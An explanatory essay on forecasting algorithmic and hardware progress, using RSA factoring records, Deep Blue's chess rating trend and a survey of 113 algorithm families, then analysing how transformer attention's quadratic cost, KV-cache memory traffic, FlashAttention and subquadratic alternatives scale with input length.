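A longer-range test came in February 2020, when an international team factored an 829-bit (250-digit) number using the equivalent of about 2,700 years on a single 2.1 GHz processor core. Extrapolating from 1999 with no algorithmic improvement, and converting by clock speed, gives about 150,000 core-years. Adding Lenstra and Verheul's assumption of steady improvement gives about 10. The team's effort should have been enough to factor a number of roughly 700 bits under the first assumption and 1,030 under the second. The conversion is crude because a modern core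 does more per clock cycle than a 1999 PC, so some of the apparent algorithmic gain comes from hardware. Still, two simple extrapolations over twenty years bracketed the result. Lenstra and Verheul were deliberately generous to attackers, which is the safer way to err in a security recommendation.

The records also grew about as steadily as the formula suggests. Each doubling of computing power buys about five more digits near 155 digits and about seven near 250, so exponential growth in computing power should produce nearly linear growth in digits. Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, found growth of about 5.5 digits a year over two decades. From 1999 to 2020, the rate was 4.6. Grace also found that the computing time behind the records had increased about ten-thousand-fold since 1990. Much of the progress therefore came from using more computation.

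These estimates assume that nobody finds a fundamentally better algorithm. Lenstra and Verheul warned that "a single bright idea" could make any popular system much weaker, as had happened to one family of encryption methods in the 1980s. Lenstra and colleagues (2003) wrote that, as far as they knew, nobody had properly tested extrapolating the sieve's settings from 512 to 1,024 bits.

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes progress in attacking a proposed signature scheme and a reduced version of the AES cipher. Neither result involves factoring, and neither affected systems in use. In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but that the newest "post-quantum" standards were unaffected and there was no immediate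 threat to the public. US agencies had already called for a faster move to those standards, as Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in The Record.

The companies did not name the affected systems or publish their methods, so the public can't tell whether the factoring estimates have changed. The published formula is the same, but someone who relies on it should now consider a sudden break more likely than they would have in 2025.

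### Chess and the date of Deep Blue's win

A chess program looks ahead by trying its own moves, the replies to them, and so on. With about 35 legal moves in a typical position, looking one level further would take 35 times the work. Programs can skip lines of play that a sensible opponent would never allow, which at best reduces the factor to the square root of 35, or about 6. According to Grace, David Levy and Monty Newborn estimated in 1991 that one more level did take a sixfold increase in speed. The work of looking d levels ahead therefore grows roughly as 6ᵈ.

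How much exponential growth in computation limits a chess program depends on how much each extra level of search improves its play. In the 1970s Ken Thompson played versions of his program Belle against each other to isolate the effect of speed. Each extra level added about 200 Elo points for ratings between 1,400 and 2,000, and less above that. A player with a 200-point advantage scores about 76% against the weaker player.

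These two numbers are enough for a forecast. Doubling a computer's speed adds log 2 / log 6, or 0.39, of a level, which is about 77 points. If speed doubles every 18 months, programs gain about 52 points a year. At that rate, the best programs, rated around 2,000 in 1980, would reach Garry Kasparov's mid-1990s rating of about 2,800 in 1995. Measured trends give similar dates. Grace reports growth of about 50 points a year between 1985 and 2007, which implies 1996. A calculation that L. Stephen Coles published in 1994 gave about 40 a year since 1960, which implies 2000. Deep Blue beat Kasparov in May 1997.

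This calculation was made afterwards, and two errors in it probably cancel. Gains per level shrink above 2,000 points, so faster hardware should have delivered less than 52 points a year, but better software made up the difference. Grace's best guess is that hardware accounted for about half of the progress, and on equal hardware one leading program gained about 200 points between its 2006 version and a later one. The date was also partly luck, because Kasparov had won the first match in 1996 and the second was close. A careful forecaster in 1985 could have defended a range of about 1993 to 2003, which is far better than most predictions about AI from that period.

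The computation required grew exponentially, but so did computing power, so strength rose roughly steadily, with no sign of stalling at the human level. Deep learning's power laws show a similar pattern.

### A survey of 113 problems

People remember Poisson's equation, factoring and chess partly because the progress was so large, so they are a biased sample. Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, reduced this bias by studying the problems that textbooks treated as important. They used 57 textbooks from 11 areas of computing, roughly one per area for each decade since the 1960s. This gave 113 "families" of algorithms that solve the same problem, such as sorting a list by comparing its items. They then searched more than 1,137 research papers for every improvement.

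Sherry and Thompson counted an algorithm as an improvement only if it lowered the worst-case growth rate and always gave an exact answer. They used the growth rates to compute each algorithm family's gain at three input sizes, then compared the average yearly gain with the improvement in processor speed on a standard benchmark from 1978 to 2017.

| Input size n | Families that improved faster than hardware | Yearly gain of the median family |
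|---|---|---|
| 1 thousand | 18% | 6% |
| 1 million | 30% | 15% |
| 1 billion | 43% | 28% |

Just under half of the algorithm families showed little or no improvement at any of these input sizes. Some already had the best possible growth rate, and others remained intractable. Another 14% improved by more than 1,000% a year on average, typically because a polynomial algorithm replaced an exponential one. The median family improved faster than hardware only for input sizes above about a trillion.

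Progress within an algorithm family usually came in a few large jumps. For example, the first algorithm for finding the run of adjacent numbers with the largest sum in a list of n numbers, from 1977, took n³ steps. By 1982 there was one that took n steps, which is a trillion times fewer for a list of a million numbers. The growth rate can't improve further, because any method has to read the whole list.

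The survey also gives base rates for premise 1, at least for the period before AI systems did this kind of research. Between 1940 and 2019, a problem whose best algorithm took about n² steps had a 0.5% chance per year of moving to n steps, and one at n³ had a 1.55% chance per year of moving to n². Over ten years, those rates come to about 5% and 14%. Results from autumn 2026 suggest that the rate of theoretical improvement is now much higher, but so far the gains in the best-known cases are too small to move a problem from one of these classes to the next.

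Sherry and Thompson tested whether ignoring constant factors had distorted their results. They worked out the actual number of steps for the first and last algorithms in 65% of the algorithm families, often by counting loops in the original papers. The gains were nearly the same as those calculated from growth rates alone, so a textbook algorithm with a lower growth rate usually doesn't have a much larger constant.

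That is good evidence against treating galactic algorithms as typical. It is weaker for the hardest cases, because the algorithms whose steps are hard to count are probably the complicated ones. Sherry and Thompson give fast matrix multiplication as an example. Step counts in a paper also don't measure running time on a machine, and judging algorithms by worst-case growth can favor the wrong one, as it did with the ellipsoid method.

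### What the successful forecasts had in common

The factoring and chess forecasts both started from a measurement at a realistic size. Thompson's matches measured how much each extra level of search improved play, and the 1999 factorization measured the computation needed to factor a 512-bit number. Without the 1999 measurement to set its constant, the factoring formula is wrong by a factor of nearly 70 at 155 digits. The growth rate was needed only to extrapolate from one practical size to another. Forecasters who start from the growth rate without a measurement have to guess the constant, and that guess can matter more than the exponent.

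The algorithm also stayed roughly the same over the forecast period. Teams still used the number field sieve in 2020, and chess programs of the 1990s still won by searching deeply, with improvements that arrived in small steps. Growth rates predict how much computation a known method will need much better than they predict which method people will use. Someone in 1950 who knew how much computation over-relaxation needed to solve Poisson's equation could have predicted very well how much it would need on a larger grid. But the same calculation would have overestimated the computation needed to solve the equation in 1984 by a factor of nearly 400 at n = 64, because multigrid had arrived.

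In two of the three cases, the standard for an answer was also fixed. A proposed factor of N is useless unless it divides N, and engineers solving Poisson's equation needed a set accuracy, though they could still reach it with a smaller grid. Chess was the exception because a program only has to play better than its opponent. The chess forecast worked because ratings measured what people cared about. Go programs also had ratings, but AlphaGo broke the trend.

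Finally, the operations that people counted were the ones that limited what they could compute. Lenstra and Verheul checked this for factoring. With older sieving programs, a processor with twice the clock speed was often only slightly faster, because it spent most of its time waiting for memory. With a newer sieving method, a typical step took 15.8 seconds on a 133 MHz processor and 3.6 seconds on a 450 MHz one, so extrapolating from processor speed was reasonable.

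Keyes gives an example where total operations are the wrong thing to count. A simulation of waves on a three-dimensional grid with 1,000 points per side takes a day on some machine. With 10,000 points per side there are 1,000 times as many points, and a machine with 1,000 times as many processors can update them all in the same time. But the finer grid also needs ten times as many time steps, and each step has to wait for the one before it, so the simulation takes ten days. With 100,000 points per side and proportionally more processors, it takes about three months.

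## What attention costs as the input gets longer

Counting operations can mislead forecasts about attention, as it would have for Keyes's wave simulation. "Quadratic" describes the number of arithmetic operations, but under premise 5 the resource counted must be the one that limits what people can run. *All About Rooflines*, a chapter of the online AI textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, gives three limits on any computation: how fast the chip does arithmetic, how fast it moves data, and how much data it can store. Longer inputs increase the demands on all three, but at different rates.

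### One attention layer, step by step

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced the transformer, the design behind most large language models. A transformer represents each token as a list of d numbers and passes these lists through a stack of similar layers. The number d is the model's width. In each layer, the program does the following for every token:

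1. It multiplies the token's list by three learned d×d tables of numbers to get a query, a key and a value. The query works like a search request, the key like a label to match against it, and the value holds the information to pass on.
2. It compares the query with the key of every earlier token by multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results. This gives one score per earlier token.
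3. It turns the scores into weights with a function called softmax, which raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total. Scores of 0 and 1.1 become roughly 1 and 3, so the weights are 25% and 75%.
4. It adds up the values of the earlier tokens, each multiplied by its weight.
5. It multiplies the sum by a fourth d×d table. A feed-forward network then expands the result to 4d numbers and shrinks it back to d.

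Real models split the queries, keys and values into several "heads" that each compute their own weights, but this leaves the total arithmetic about the same.

A multiply-add is one multiplication followed by one addition. For the token at position n, the scores take nd multiply-adds and the weighted sum takes another nd, so attention takes 2nd. The four tables take 4d² and the feed-forward network takes 8d², for a total of 12d² however long the input is. Attention overtakes the rest at n = 6d, which is about 49,000 tokens for a model with d = 8,192. In that model, attention at position one million takes about 20 times as many multiply-adds as everything else.

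Below n = 6d, the quadratic part of the cost is smaller than the linear part, as with the program in an earlier section that takes 10,000n + n² steps. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, from How To Scale Your Model, puts the crossover at 8d because it assumes a newer "gated" feed-forward network with a third table. It concludes that the quadratic cost is "not actually a huge obstacle" to training large models on longer contexts. The crossover comes at shorter lengths in narrower models, so the quadratic cost is a larger obstacle for small models.

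### The same count for a 2026 model

Mistral Medium 3.5 is an open-weight model, so anyone can download it. NVIDIA's *Mistral Medium 3.5* lists 88 layers, a width of 12,288, 96 heads for queries, and 8 for keys and values. A configuration file on Hugging Face for a model with the same dimensions lists a head size of 128 and a gated feed-forward network 28,672 wide.

In each layer, the query and output matrices each take 151 million multiply-adds per token. The key and value matrices take only 12.6 million each because they have fewer heads. The feed-forward network takes 1,057 million, which brings the total to 1.38 billion. Attending to earlier tokens takes another 24,576 multiply-adds for each one, so it matches that total at position 56,320, or about 4.6d. At the end of the model's context window of 262,144 tokens, it takes 4.7 times as many multiply-adds as the rest of the layer.

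Mixture-of-experts models send each token through only a few of many small feed-forward networks. They tend to be narrower, so attention overtakes the rest of the model's computation at shorter inputs. The *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) describes one with a width of 4,096 and 129 such networks per layer. If each token uses nine of them and the attention heads split the width evenly, the crossover comes at about 22,000 tokens.

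On average, only half the prompt comes before a given token, so reading a prompt of N tokens takes N²d multiply-adds of attention per layer, provided the program skips comparisons with later tokens. The table gives the total for all 88 layers of Mistral Medium 3.5. The prompts in the last two rows are longer than the model's context window.

| Prompt length (tokens) | Attention | Everything else | Total | Increase over the row above |
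|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.1 × 10¹⁴ | 1.2 × 10¹⁵ | 1.3 × 10¹⁵ | |
| 100,000 | 1.1 × 10¹⁶ | 1.2 × 10¹⁶ | 2.3 × 10¹⁶ | × 17 |
| 1 million | 1.1 × 10¹⁸ | 1.2 × 10¹⁷ | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ | × 52 |
| 10 million | 1.1 × 10²⁰ | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ | 1.1 × 10²⁰ | × 91 |

Lee's rule that ten times as many tokens take a hundred times the computing power is thus inaccurate for prompts under 100,000 tokens but fairly accurate above a million. Extrapolating from the growth between 10,000 and 100,000 tokens would underestimate the computing power needed for longer prompts.

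### Reading a prompt and writing an answer

A model reads its whole prompt at once but writes its answer one token at a time. To avoid reprocessing the whole text for each new token, the program stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens in a KV cache, and computes a query, key and value only for the newest token. At 100,000 tokens, the cache cuts the arithmetic for one new token of Mistral Medium 3.5 from 2.3 × 10¹⁶ multiply-adds to 3.4 × 10¹¹, a factor of about 68,000. The arithmetic per new token then grows only linearly with the length of the text.

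But the cache takes up memory, and the chip has to read all of it for every new token. How To Scale Your Model gives the example of a model with 64 layers and a width of 8,192 that stores each number in one byte. Each token adds 2 × 64 × 8,192 bytes, or about one megabyte, so 8,192 tokens fill 8 gigabytes. A million tokens for one user would fill about a terabyte.

Mistral Medium 3.5 needs less, because each of its 8 key-value heads serves 12 query heads. With two bytes per number, the cache takes 2 × 88 × 8 × 128 × 2 bytes, or about 360 kilobytes per token. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, gives the same figure for the older Mistral Large 2 and notes that at 100,000 tokens the chips must read 36 gigabytes to generate each new token.

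Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, can read 3.3 terabytes per second from its main memory and do about 10¹⁵ operations per second on 16-bit numbers. Reading 36 gigabytes would take one chip 11 milliseconds. The attention arithmetic on that data would take 0.4 milliseconds, so the arithmetic units would be idle about 96% of the time. Adding chips would speed up both steps without changing the ratio.

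Serving many users together doesn't change this either, because the chips can read the model's weights (its learned numbers) once for everyone but must read a separate cache for each user. Erdil calculates that, at 100,000 tokens per user, reading the caches takes longer than reading the 244 gigabytes of Mistral Large 2's weights once there are more than seven users. Singh (2026) derives similar crossover lengths for several chips in *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall*, and finds that compressing the cache brings almost no speedup for inputs shorter than those lengths.

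When reading a prompt, by contrast, the program can compare many queries with the stored keys each time it loads them onto the chip. On the Google chips that *How To Scale Your Model* uses as its example, arithmetic becomes the limit on speed from about 240 tokens. *KV Admission* (2025) reports the same pattern on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model. Quadratic arithmetic took up most of the time spent reading long prompts, while memory traffic slowed down the writing.

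The total amount of data read from the cache over a long session still grows quadratically, because each new token requires a read of everything before it. If a model with Mistral Medium 3.5's dimensions wrote a million tokens, its chips would read about 180 petabytes of cache, which would take one H100 15 hours at full memory bandwidth. Processing a million-token prompt would take the same chip about 40 minutes of arithmetic at full speed. Both times grow quadratically, but writing takes more than 20 times as long and depends on memory bandwidth instead of arithmetic speed. This is one reason companies charge more for output tokens than for input tokens.

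Engineers can reduce the traffic by having a small model draft several tokens, which the large model checks in one pass over its cache. With five drafted tokens and an 80% chance that the large model accepts each one, Erdil's formula gives about 3.4 tokens per pass, so the 15 hours would fall to about 4.5 hours.

### Sharing or compressing keys and values

Mistral Medium 3.5 has 96 heads and shares keys and values among groups of 12. If each head had its own, the cache would be 12 times as large, or about 430 gigabytes at 100,000 tokens. Sharing doesn't change the amount of attention arithmetic, because every query head still computes its own scores.

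DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model, compresses keys and values instead. For each token, each layer stores one list of 512 numbers rather than the 32,768 needed to store separate keys and values for all 128 heads. The cache takes about 60 kilobytes per token, a sixth of Mistral's. But each head has to work with lists of 512 numbers instead of 128, which quadruples the attention arithmetic. Erdil finds that arithmetic rather than memory traffic often becomes the limit for such models at contexts as short as 10,000 tokens.

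The answer to premise 5 therefore differs among models that all use "quadratic" attention. Faster arithmetic barely helps a model with shared keys write long texts, so a forecast should track memory bandwidth. For models with compressed keys, it should track arithmetic speed. A company can also choose a design to suit whichever resource is cheaper, so this year's bottleneck is weak evidence about the bottleneck in 2029. *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) lists 59 model releases up to September 2026. Some recent ones, including Mistral Medium 3.5, still use full attention with shared keys in every layer, while others replace it in most layers with methods that use fewer resources.

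### Recurrent networks and the cost of working in order

Before 2017, most translation systems used recurrent networks, which update a fixed-size memory after each token. The arithmetic per layer grows as n·d² for a recurrent network and as n²·d for attention, where n is the number of tokens and d is the vector size. Based on growth rate alone, recurrent networks should have been the better choice for long texts.

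"Attention Is All You Need" gives three reasons to prefer attention to recurrence. One is that attention takes less computation on short inputs such as sentences. At the model's width of 512, a 50-token sentence takes roughly 50² × 512, or 1.3 million, operations in an attention layer, against 50 × 512², or 13 million, in a recurrent layer. This is the crossover problem again, since attention takes fewer operations only while the input length n is below the width d.

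A recurrent network also can't process token 50 until it has finished token 49. An attention layer handles all the tokens of a known text at the same time, in a number of steps that doesn't depend on length. AI chips are fast because they do thousands of multiplications at once, so a chain of small steps wastes most of their capacity. If a recurrent layer of width 8,192 needs one matrix multiplication per token, each token takes about 0.13 microseconds of arithmetic on an H100, but Erdil estimates that launching a program on the chip takes about 4 microseconds. If the software launched each step separately, the chip would do useful arithmetic about 3% of the time. Processing 30 texts side by side would fix most of that, but as Vaswani and colleagues note, long texts fill up the memory and limit how many can run together.

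The last reason Vaswani and colleagues gave was that shorter paths between tokens make links between distant words easier to learn. In a recurrent network, information from the first token reaches the fiftieth only by passing through every token in between, while an attention layer connects any two tokens directly.

"Attention Is All You Need" reports training a smaller transformer in 12 hours on eight chips and a larger one in three and a half days. On English-to-German translation, the larger one scored 28.4 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations. Google's recurrent system had scored 24.6 after training with about the same number of operations, by the paper's estimate. That comparison is strong evidence for the transformer, but it counts operations rather than hours, so it doesn't show how much of the speed advantage came from parallelism.

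Processing tokens in order is a disadvantage only when the text already exists, as in training or reading a prompt. Ordinary language models all write their answers one token at a time, and a fixed-size memory helps then because the chip has no growing cache to read. Some newer fixed-state models avoid the disadvantage even in training.

### FlashAttention

By 2022 researchers had proposed many approximate versions of attention whose arithmetic grew linearly, or nearly so, with input length. In *FlashAttention*, Dao, Fu and colleagues (2022) observed that many were no faster than ordinary attention in practice and that few people used them. They attributed this to designers reducing arithmetic when most of the running time went into moving data.

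The usual program for attention computed the full N-by-N table of scores, wrote it to the chip's main memory, read it back for the softmax, wrote out the weights, and read those back for the weighted sum. FlashAttention never writes this table to main memory. It loads a block of keys and values into the small, fast memory next to the processors, does all the steps for that block, and keeps only a few running totals.

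This works because softmax needs only a sum. Take the two tokens from the earlier example, whose exponentials are 1 and 3, and suppose that their values are 10 and 20. After this block, the program remembers the sum of the exponentials, 4, and the weighted sum, 1 × 10 + 3 × 20 = 70. If the next block has one token with exponential 4 and value 30, the totals become 8 and 190, and the answer is 190/8 = 23.75. The full table would give exactly the same result. (The real program also keeps track of the largest score so far, to stop the exponentials from becoming too large to store.)

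For training GPT-2 medium, a language model from 2019, on texts of 1,024 tokens, the measurements were:

| | Standard attention | FlashAttention |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic (billion operations) | 66.6 | 75.2 |
| Traffic to and from main memory (GB) | 40.3 | 4.4 |
| Running time (milliseconds) | 41.7 | 7.3 |

FlashAttention does 13% more arithmetic than standard attention, because it recomputes the attention scores when they are needed again during training, but it runs 5.7 times as fast. A prediction based on operation counts would have wrongly ranked it as the slower program.

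Dao and colleagues also compared FlashAttention with approximate methods on the Long Range Arena, a set of tasks with inputs of roughly 1,000 to 4,000 tokens. Speeds are relative to standard attention.

| Method | Growth of arithmetic | Average accuracy | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard attention | n² | 59.3 | 1.0 |
| FlashAttention | n² | 59.8 | 2.4 |
| Linformer | n | 54.9 | 2.5 |
| Linear Attention | n | 59.6 | 2.3 |
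| Performer | n | 58.9 | 1.8 |
| Reformer | n log n | 57.6 | 1.3 |

Standard attention and FlashAttention compute the same thing, so the half-point gap between them is probably noise, and Linear Attention is no less accurate than either. Only Linformer was faster than FlashAttention, and it was about five points less accurate. But when Dao and colleagues timed the attention step alone, the approximate methods started to overtake FlashAttention between 512 and 1,024 tokens. On long enough inputs, the approximate methods were still faster because their running time grows more slowly, and they could have used the same memory tricks. A version of FlashAttention that skips most blocks of the table was faster than every other method tested.

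The same experiments test the operation count from the start of this section. GPT-2 small has a width of 768, so attention should require more operations than the rest of the model beyond about 4,600 tokens. With FlashAttention, training took 2.7 days with a context of 1,024 tokens and 3.6 days with 4,096, an increase of 33%. If both runs processed the same number of tokens, the count predicts an increase of 30% if the program skips comparisons with later tokens and 55% if it doesn't. The measured increase is near the low end of that range and far below the fourfold increase in time per token that "quadratic" might suggest. The standard software took 4.7 days with the shorter context, longer than FlashAttention took with the longer one.

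FlashAttention doesn't store the table, so its memory use grows linearly with input length. The survey *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) notes that arithmetic and memory traffic still grow quadratically, though the constant for the traffic is far smaller.

### Attention programs in 2026

Each new generation of chips has moved the bottleneck. Nvidia's Blackwell B200 does matrix multiplication more than twice as fast as the H100, but the unit that computes exponentials for the softmax still handles only 16 per clock cycle in each of the chip's processors, the same as on the H100. For one block of 256 queries and 128 keys, *FlashAttention-4* (Zadouri, Hoehnerbach and colleagues, 2026) counts 2,048 cycles for the matrix multiplications and 2,048 for the exponentials. On the H100 the multiplications would have taken 4,096 cycles, so the exponentials could easily fit alongside them.

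The program computed 10% to 25% of the exponentials with a short polynomial on other parts of the processor, and overlapped the remaining work more tightly. It reached up to 1,613 trillion operations per second, 71% of the chip's theoretical maximum, and was up to 1.3 times as fast as Nvidia's library.

By September 2026, *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling* (Stashuk, Yu and Shah, 2026) had made a similar program another 7.3% faster on average. In one profile, on inputs of 8,192 tokens, the matrix units were busy for about 2,048 of every 2,125 cycles, so eliminating the remaining idle time would make the program only 3.7% faster. This step is most of the work of reading a very long prompt. Its running time now closely follows the operation count, so premise 5 holds much better than it did in 2021.

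That result covers attention in which every token attends to every other, on one type of chip. In language models, each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, and there the new program was 1.5% slower than FlashAttention-4 when reading. The comparison could change again on Nvidia's B300, which computes exponentials twice as fast as the B200. The operation count is still a poor guide to speed on short inputs. *Ask, Don't Equip* (2026) reports that attention programs written by AI coding agents were twice as fast as FlashAttention-4 on a set of unusual, mostly small cases. This was mostly because the programs launched faster, while the computations themselves ran at nearly the same speed.

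The matrix units are already 96% busy, so better scheduling can't repeat the gains of 2022. Programs can still reduce the computation in each operation, as *FLAMIA* (2026) does by using 4-bit and 8-bit numbers in place of 16-bit ones, but the number of bits can only be cut so far. Larger savings on very long prompts have to come from comparing fewer pairs of tokens.

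## Attention methods that cost less than quadratic time

Developers could avoid comparing every pair of tokens in two ways. They could compute ordinary attention with a faster algorithm, as Strassen's algorithm does for matrix multiplication, or replace attention with an operation that needs less computation and still gives a good model. Premise 6 holds only if both fail. Theorists have good evidence that no faster algorithm exists in general, and engineers have had mixed but improving results with replacements.

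### What the lower bounds rule out

The theoretical evidence comes from orthogonal vectors (OV), the problem of finding two vectors of zeros and ones, among those given, that never have a 1 in the same position. Duman Keles, Wijewardena and Hegde (2022), in *On the Computational Complexity of Self-Attention*, showed that a fast program for attention would also solve OV quickly. They first convert OV into the problem of deciding, given two sets of n vectors, whether some vector in the first set shares at least t ones with some vector in the second. Each vector in the first set becomes a query, and each vector in the second, multiplied by C = 2 ln n, becomes a key, so the score of a pair is C times the number of ones it shares.

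For each query, attention raises e to the power of each score and adds up the results. If no pair shares t ones, every sum is at most n·e^(C(t−1)). If some pair does, its query's sum is at least e^(Ct), which is e^C/n = n times that limit. With a thousand vectors, that is a factor of a thousand, so a program can tell from the sums whether such a pair exists even if each sum is off by 50%. This version leaves out softmax's division by the total, but Duman Keles and colleagues have another that includes it.

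In 2023, Josh Alman and Zhao Song found that when queries and keys have about log n numbers each, the number of steps attention takes depends on how large those numbers are. If they are all much smaller than √(log n), attention takes barely more than n steps. If they can be as large as a constant times √(log n), it takes about n² steps.

Small attention scores allow a faster approximation because eˣ is close to 1 + x when x is near zero. The unnormalized sum for a query q is roughly Σvⱼ + q·Σkⱼvⱼ, where kⱼ and vⱼ are the keys and values. A program can compute those two sums once and reuse them for every query. Larger scores need more terms of the series for eˣ, and the number of terms soon becomes unmanageable. But a model needs large scores to concentrate its attention on one token in a long text.

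Gupta, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Subquadratic Algorithms and Hardness for Attention with Any Temperature*, allowed scores of any size. They found an algorithm that takes about n^(2−1/d) steps when queries have a fixed length d. They also showed that attention becomes quadratic if d grows with n at all quickly, where "quickly" means 2 to a constant times log* n. (log* n is the number of times one has to take the logarithm of n to get down to 1, which is at most 5 for any input that anyone will ever store.)

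*Softmax Attention with Any Temperature in Fixed Dimension* (Huang and Chen, 2026) lowered the exponent to 2 − 2/(⌊d/2⌋ + 1), which makes the running time near-linear for d = 2 or 3 and n^(4/3) for d = 4 or 5. But each attention head in Mistral Medium 3.5 has d = 128, which gives an exponent of 1.969. At a million tokens the speedup is at most a factor of 1.5, and a single hidden factor of log n, about 20, would more than cancel it.

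Most of these results did not rule out fast approximation. Alman and Song's bound applies only to algorithms whose error is below n^(−C) for some large constant C, so it permitted a linear-time algorithm with an error of n^(−100), which would be as good as exact. *Efficiently Approximating Attention Is Hard* (Haverbeck, Amo Alonso et al., September 2026) proves, assuming SETH, that if all values lie between 0 and 1, no algorithm with an exponent below 2 can guarantee an error smaller than 1/2 on every input. An algorithm that always answers 1/2 already guarantees an error of at most 1/2.

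| Result | Numbers per query (d) | Size of the numbers | Error ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duman Keles and colleagues | more than any constant × log n | about d^1.5 | any relative error below 100% in each entry |
| Alman and Song | constant × log n | constant × √(log n) | n^(−C) for some large C |
| Gupta and colleagues | 2^(constant × log* n) | a power of n | some constant |
| Haverbeck and colleagues | constant × log n | constant × √(log n) | anything below 1/2 |

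All four papers assume SETH, which was refuted in October 2026. Huang and Chen point out that the proofs by Alman and Song and by Gupta and colleagues go through OV, so their results still hold if the OV conjecture is true. The same applies to the 2022 proof, which starts from OV. Haverbeck and colleagues build on the same closest-pair problem as Alman and Song, so their bound probably holds under the OV conjecture too.

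The evidence that attention needs quadratic time is only as strong as the orthogonal vectors (OV) conjecture, which is still open. According to Chukhin, the best known algorithm for vectors with c·log n entries takes n^(2−1/O(log c)) steps, so its exponent approaches 2 as c grows. Refuting the conjecture would remove the evidence for the attention bounds but would not supply a faster way to compute attention, because the reductions show only that a fast attention algorithm would give a fast OV algorithm.

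These theorems concern guarantees that hold on every input, and language covers only some inputs. Lufkin, Dawes and colleagues (2026), in *Subquadratic Attention with a Hierarchical Tree-Structured Indexer*, agree that a text of random tokens, any of which the model might have to retrieve, would need full quadratic attention. But when they measured a real model's attention at about 64,000 tokens, 90% of a head's attention typically fell on 15% of the text in fiction books, 11.7% in coding tasks and 2.3% in RULER, a set of 13 synthetic tests that ask a model to find or combine facts in long filler. In the fiction books, the number of tokens that mattered also grew more slowly than the text did, at least up to 256,000 tokens. The lower bounds don't apply to a method that works only on texts like these, so premise 3 is doubtful even before considering premise 6.

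### Early approximations

Researchers began exploiting such structure around 2020. Reformer sorts queries and keys into buckets with a hash function and compares only those in the same bucket. Linformer compresses the keys into a fixed number of summaries. Performer uses random projections to replace the exponential with a product, so that a program can add up the keys once, as in the 1 + x example. None displaced ordinary attention, partly because FlashAttention made the exact computation about as fast as these methods at the sequence lengths people used then.

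Performer is also subject to the limit that Alman and Song later made precise. Its error guarantee holds when queries and keys are small, but the number of projections it needs rises steeply as they grow.

### Models with a memory of constant size

A fixed-state model reads a text once and keeps a memory of fixed size instead of a key for every token, so the total work grows linearly with the text's length. Recurrent networks and state space models work this way, as does sliding-window attention, in which each token attends only to the last few thousand tokens.

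A model with a fixed memory of S bits cannot reproduce every long text, and the proof does not rely on any unproven conjecture. The memory has 2^S possible states. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000ⁿ texts of n tokens, so once n exceeds S/16.6 there are more texts than states. Two different texts must then leave the model in the same state, so it will continue both in the same way and cannot reproduce both. The same limit applies to reporting any single token on request, because asking for each token in turn would recover the whole text.

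The argument assumes that the question comes after the text. If the question comes first and specifies which fact to look for, a model needs very little memory.

Kubicek, Caciolai and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Sparse Attention*, ran a direct test of what happens in practice. They trained several versions of a small model with 24 layers, 18 of which were a fixed-state design. In one version the other six layers used full attention, and in another they used a sliding window of 2,560 tokens, which made the whole model fixed-state. The two did about equally well on commonsense questions. These are their scores on RULER:

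| Length in tokens | Six layers of full attention | Six layers of sliding window |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 53.9 | 26.7 |
| 32,000 | 38.1 | 5.9 |
| 128,000 | 34.7 | 3.0 |

The model failed too early for the counting bound to explain it. If each stored number takes two bytes, the sliding windows alone hold about 63 million bits, enough for 3.8 million random tokens, and the model failed at a thirtieth of that length or less. The theorem correctly implies that a fixed-state model must eventually fail, but it is useless for predicting when. Real models fail early because training doesn't teach them to store information anywhere near that densely.

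Developers responded with hybrids, which use fixed-state layers for most of the model and full attention for the rest. Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, for example, has ten full-attention layers among its fixed-state ones. If a quarter of the layers use full attention, the quadratic part of the computation shrinks to a quarter, so the same amount of computation can handle twice the length. The full-attention layers still scale quadratically, so they take most of the time at long enough lengths.

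The Chinese company MiniMax used linear attention in seven of every eight layers of its large models of early 2025, but returned to full attention throughout with M2 in October 2025. According to MiniMax, the hybrid models had matched full attention on the standard benchmarks of the time, but at larger scale they were worse at complex reasoning with many steps. Finding such flaws took expensive experiments, and the software for full attention was so much more mature that linear attention saved less computation in practice than in theory. MiniMax didn't rule out switching again once contexts got longer relative to the available computing power.

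That is decent evidence for premise 6 as of 2025, because a company with strong reasons to want attention that needs less compute built it, sold it, and then returned to quadratic attention.

### Sparse attention and its indexer

DeepSeek's V3.2-Exp model, released in September 2025, uses a small extra component called an indexer to give every earlier token a rough score, then runs ordinary attention only on the 2,048 tokens with the highest scores. The indexer scores tokens separately for each query, so the model can still attend to any part of the text. DeepSeek cut its API prices by half or more on the day of the release, but this is only weak evidence about costs because companies set prices for many reasons.

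*AttentionIndex* (2026) gives the scoring rule. The indexer has its own short queries and keys. To score an earlier token, it multiplies the new token's queries by that token's key, sets negative results to zero, and adds up the rest with learned weights. This takes much less computation than full attention, but the indexer still has to do it for every earlier token.

That is why the gain is only a constant factor. Suppose that scoring a token takes a twentieth as much work as attending to it. For a new token at position n, full attention takes n units of work, and the sparse method takes n/20 for scoring plus 2,048 for attention. The speedup is 10 at 41,000 tokens, 19.2 at a million and 19.9 at ten million, and never reaches 20. A factor of 20 multiplies the length of text that a given amount of compute can handle by √20, or about 4.5. This one-time gain is worth about four years of progress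 if compute per task doubles annually.

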